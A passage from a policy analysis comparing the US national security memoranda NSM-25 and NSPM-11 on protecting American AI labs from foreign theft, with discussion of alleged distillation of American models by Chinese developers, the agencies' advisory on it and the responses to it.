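The advisory gives outside readers little means of telling which. Its accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot cite only DeepSeek's own technical report, and only to dispute the company's claim that training cost $5.6 million. The agencies call that figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no independent accounting. SecureWorld also found no direct evidence in the advisory that the Chinese state directed the campaigns. A claim that the state knew of them is weaker than a claim that it directed them, and much weaker than a claim of an operation by an intelligence service, which was the concern of section 3.2 of NSM-25.

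Some details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had come out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

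The companies' disclosures support the main allegation despite these slips, but the slips suggest that the lists need to be read with care. The agencies drew partly on industry disclosures, so the advisory is not a fully independent confirmation of what OpenAI and Anthropic had said. Both companies can see their own logs, which are good evidence that someone collected answers in bulk, but they also compete with the companies they accused.

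The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is harder to assess. If we assume, for illustration, that an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. But volume is a poor measure of value, because developers teach a model to reason and write software in the later stages of training, which use far less data. A few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal at that point. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improved a model.

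A regular way to exchange information with other labs would be the most useful addition for a lab's security team. The agencies recommend one, but SecureWorld observes that they do not specify who would convene it or what legal protection participants would have. Officials may have privately given individual labs more specific warnings after April, but the published advisory does not show whether they did, or how quickly.

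### The dispute over distillation

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also accused some American companies of imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

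The ministry had used a similar defence in July, after the accusation against Moonshot. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible, but the second defends something the ministry says did not happen. The comparison with American companies is also incomplete. Many Chinese models have openly published weights, often under licences that permit distillation, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Whether those restrictions are fair is a separate question, and an awkward one for American developers, who face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission.

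Large American companies have also defended distillation. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, according to Caixin Global. The signatories called distillation essential for improving and evaluating models. They asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection, which they said should be addressed by targeted legal and commercial rules. Several signatories benefit from openly available models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face hosts them. The letter and the advisory partly agree, since the three agencies also call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique".

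## What the Trump administration kept, dropped and changed

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which Biden had asked for NSM-25, but NSM-25 itself remained formally in force until June 5, 2026.

In *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the law firm Covington left open whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. The firm expected some continuity because in 2019 Trump had signed an order calling for a plan to protect critical American AI technologies from foreign competitors and adversaries.

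Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, predicted that Trump would probably keep or expand the provisions on foreign threats, perhaps aiming them openly at China. He expected the White House to finish the review of intelligence priorities before the inauguration, and thought its recommendations would help the new administration set its own priorities and choose targets for export controls and tariffs. But he warned that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole memorandum and replace parts of it as needed, which is roughly what happened.

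Shaw also pointed out that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum long before he rescinds it. So although NSM-25 was still in force in December 2025, that is poor evidence that anyone was working on it.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump released in July 2025, encourages open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and modify. This bears indirectly on theft, because a developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to guard them, though it may still want to protect its training methods and unreleased models. The plan also told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, an early sign of the interest in foreign AI that Trump later wrote into NSPM-11.

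### Threat assessments and staff cuts

In ODNI (2025), an annual assessment of the main threats to the United States, US intelligence agencies wrote that China was advancing in science and technology through investments, theft of intellectual property, cyber operations, talent recruitment and international collaborations. Biden had listed nearly the same methods in NSM-25. The agencies also described a Chinese strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and accused China of stealing hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from firms on three continents. They did not say how much of it concerned AI.

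A year later, AI had its own section in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) presented this as a rise in AI's importance. But the agencies wrote about AI as a field of competition and a tool of war, and did not mention theft from American AI developers. They attributed China's progress to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. In the cyber section, they called China the most active threat to private-sector networks and warned that North Korean IT workers use false credentials to get jobs at companies. Both warnings could apply to AI labs, but the agencies did not single them out.

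The agencies appear to have remained interested. ODNI released the assessment on March 18, 2026, and five weeks later Kratsios announced that the government had information about industrial-scale distillation. Officials probably had some of that information in March and left it out of the public version.

Steptoe's *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025) told businesses that the yearly report gives insight into how the agencies will prioritise collection. There is some evidence for this. ODNI put transnational criminals first in 2025, and in 2026 Gabbard said that the assessment followed the order of priorities in Trump's National Security Strategy, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). But the classified ranking may differ from the published assessment, because it sets out what the agencies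 most need to find out rather than describing dangers. The agencies might understand a serious danger so well that more collection would add little, and know almost nothing about a smaller one.

The cuts at ODNI are better evidence about capacity than about priorities. In 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation to shrink the office by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. She had already removed more than 500 staff, according to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*. She moved the core work of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center into other parts of ODNI, arguing that it duplicated their work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center kept the job of deterring foreign spies, but its stated focus also included security clearance reform and leak investigations.

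AI companies could benefit from some of this, since faster clearances would let more of their employees receive classified warnings. But leak investigations could take staff time away from tracking foreign spying on them. The cuts may have had little effect on intelligence collection, because agencies such as the CIA, FBI and NSA do most of it. ODNI ranks topics and coordinates the agencies, and Trump gave it more of both kinds of work in NSPM-11.

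### The two memoranda compared

Most of NSPM-11 is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. As in NSM-25, only a few clauses are about protecting the companies that make it.

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help for AI developers | "Appropriate Government assistance", as necessary; no agency or deadline | Partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days; four officials responsible |
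| Possible recipients | Industry, civil society and universities | Private companies |
| Intelligence priorities | Review how well they cover foreign intelligence threats to the American AI sector | Prioritise collection and analysis on foreign AI that threatens the United States |
| Supply chain | ODNI lists weak points and agencies reduce the risks | A general aim of resilience; no list |
| Foreign investment | CFIUS considers whether a deal gives access to AI secrets | No provision |
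| Security guidance | Unclassified guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats, where appropriate | Baseline security practices for the national security agencies |
| Classified annex | Accompanied the memorandum | Due within 90 days |

NSPM-11 is stronger on help for developers because Biden's published text named no responsible agency. In section 4(c), Trump named the Secretary of War (his title for the Secretary of Defense), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, and gave them a deadline of October 3, 2026. He also named distillation as a threat, which Biden had not done in section 3.2. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* traced this addition to the White House's accusations in April 2026.

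The published text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent of the supply-chain list or the foreign-investment instruction. Shaw had expected Trump to build on both and to be more explicit about China, which NSPM-11 does not name either. Losing the investment instruction may make little practical difference. It built on a 2022 executive order about CFIUS that NSPM-11 does not mention, so the committee can probably still ask whether an investor would gain access to a lab's training methods. The supply-chain list is a greater loss, because Biden had told ODNI to keep it up to date and the other agencies to keep acting on it. Trump may have restored either measure in the classified annex.

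### Six forms of help

Section 4(c) lists six things that the partnerships "may include". Two of them could help a lab deal with the false headhunter in the earlier example. An agency could share threat intelligence, such as his name. It could also help with personnel vetting by telling the lab that a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service, which an ordinary background check would probably miss.

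Vetting is also the most delicate of the six. An applicant cannot easily contest secret information, and a nervous lab might turn people away because they have relatives in China. Trump set no specific rules for vetting in NSPM-11. A check at hiring would also have been little use against Linwei Ding, who allegedly began copying files about three years after Google hired him. To catch a case like his, agencies would have to keep checking employees for years, which would be much more intrusive.

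The other four forms of help are more technical:

- **Joint red-team exercises.** Specialists from an agency and a company attack an AI system as an adversary would, so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find.
- **Security research.** Agencies would support research that private companies cannot undertake alone.
- **Data-centre protection.** This covers both physical security and cybersecurity. It matters because anyone who gets into the machines that run a model may be able to copy its weights.
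- **Technical support like that given to defence contractors.** The comparison is with the Defense Industrial Base, the companies that supply the armed forces. A lab would not have to be one of those suppliers to receive similar support.

All of this is optional for the companies, and the phrase "may include" lets the agencies choose what help to offer. The four officials could comply by signing a few research agreements, without sharing any intelligence. As with NSM-25, the work depends on funding from Congress, and no company can sue to obtain the help.

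Trump addressed NSPM-11 to the director of the FBI and the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, but gave neither a role in section 4(c). This is odd for a counterintelligence programme, since the FBI would be mainly responsible for a case like the false headhunter's. The FBI can still warn a lab under its existing powers, which section 7 leaves intact. Agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

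Another clause could make some companies less willing to cooperate. Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in NSPM-11. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. An agency head can waive the requirement for up to a year for permitted reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. The drafters evidently saw that ending a company's contract could also cut off threat information.

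According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo's drafters had in mind a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and in response the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was also one of the developers that had reported distillation in February. Section 4(c) does not exclude a company in such a dispute, and a security partnership need not involve selling anything to the government. Still, a lab might hesitate to show its security weaknesses to a department with which it is in a dispute.

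### A different intelligence target

In section 4(e), Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis" of foreign AI technologies, their uses, and related policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. This is more direct than Biden's request for recommendations, but an agency following it would try to learn how capable a new Chinese model is, which chips its developer used, and what the Chinese military plans to do with it. The review in NSM-25 was instead about whether a foreign intelligence service has a source inside an American lab.

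The two tasks overlap on distillation, since an analyst who studies how a Chinese company trained its model may discover that it used Claude's answers. They overlap much less on recruitment and hacking. Finding the false headhunter requires watching the intelligence service that employs him, which may never appear in a study of foreign AI models. A push on foreign AI, like the one the Special Competitive Studies Project had asked for, could also leave analysts and linguists less time for threats to American developers.

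Rescinding NSM-25 probably did not by itself change the classified ranking of intelligence priorities, because a separate process under NSM-12 sets them. This is an inference from the published rules, since officials have never disclosed how this topic ranked under either president.

Trump's officials have had plenty of opportunities to change the topic's rank. One was the regular update of the president's list, which was due in July 2026, about a month after NSPM-11, if counted from the signing of NSM-12. They could have raised the rank, lowered it or left it unchanged without telling the public.

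The old annex, however, was part of NSM-25, so if it ordered agencies to inform AI developers, that order presumably lapsed on June 5. The replacement annex was not due until September 3, but agencies could still have warned companies in the meantime under their other powers.

### The arguments over the replacement

In its *Fact Sheet*, the White House justified replacing NSM-25 by calling Biden's memorandum outdated and saying it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. This public case had little to do with foreign spies. The complaints about mandates and vendors do not apply to section 3.2, and the fact sheet gives no reason for dropping the supply-chain list. It presents the partnerships with willing companies as new.

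In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. That work should also give more of the companies' employees clearances and access to secure rooms, which would make it easier for agencies to brief them on threats.

Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, saw the partnerships as part of a bargain. In his view, the government cannot build frontier models itself, so it offers their makers contracts, threat intelligence and help against distillation, and threatens to end the contracts to keep control of the systems it buys. If he is right, both sides have a lasting reason to cooperate, but an agency that uses its help as an incentive may be slower to help a company with nothing to offer in return.

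Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "more continuity than change" in the policies for national security agencies, but he was writing about how the government uses AI. The differences are larger in the protection of developers. His main doubt was whether the administration would carry out its written policies. That doubt also applies to section 4(c), because a lab that shares its security weaknesses has to trust the agencies to use the information only to protect the lab.

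Among other critics, the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Its complaint was about government use of AI, though it could extend to personnel vetting. Among supporters, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to hire technical talent in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. OODA Loop defended NSPM-11 in *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* as a way to speed up innovation and secure America's technological advantages. The debate focused far more on what the government should do with AI than on how to prevent its theft.

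### After the signing

Trump did not require anyone to announce the annex or the partnerships, so the public evidence about them is indirect. Outsiders could not tell an annex finished on time from one that was months late.

The NSA's best-documented dealings with the labs concern testing. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of commercial AI models. He also invited developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. In August, a top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking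 part in the voluntary programme.

In testing, the company mainly helps the government. A lab that submits a model learns something about what the model can do, but not necessarily whether a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal it. Testing could still make it easier for the NSA to warn the lab, since the two would already have contacts and a secure way to talk. It could also create a new risk if unreleased models end up on government systems, because thieves could try to steal them from there too.

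The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on distillation on September 8, five days after the annex was due. The timing may be a coincidence, and two of the three agencies have no role in section 4(c). The advisory gave companies threat information, one of the six forms of help, but gave everyone the same information. A partnership would be more valuable if it let an agency tell one lab something the agency could not publish.

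On October 1, two days before the deadline for the section 4(c) partnerships, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke about AI security at a Washington Post event. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that he described growing collaboration with industry, including model-testing work with the Commerce Department's centre. The article does not mention the partnerships. Cairncross warned that direct government involvement could slow innovation, and said that AI companies needed to secure themselves against China. The day before the event, OpenAI had publicly linked a "coordinated" distillation campaign to Moonshot AI.
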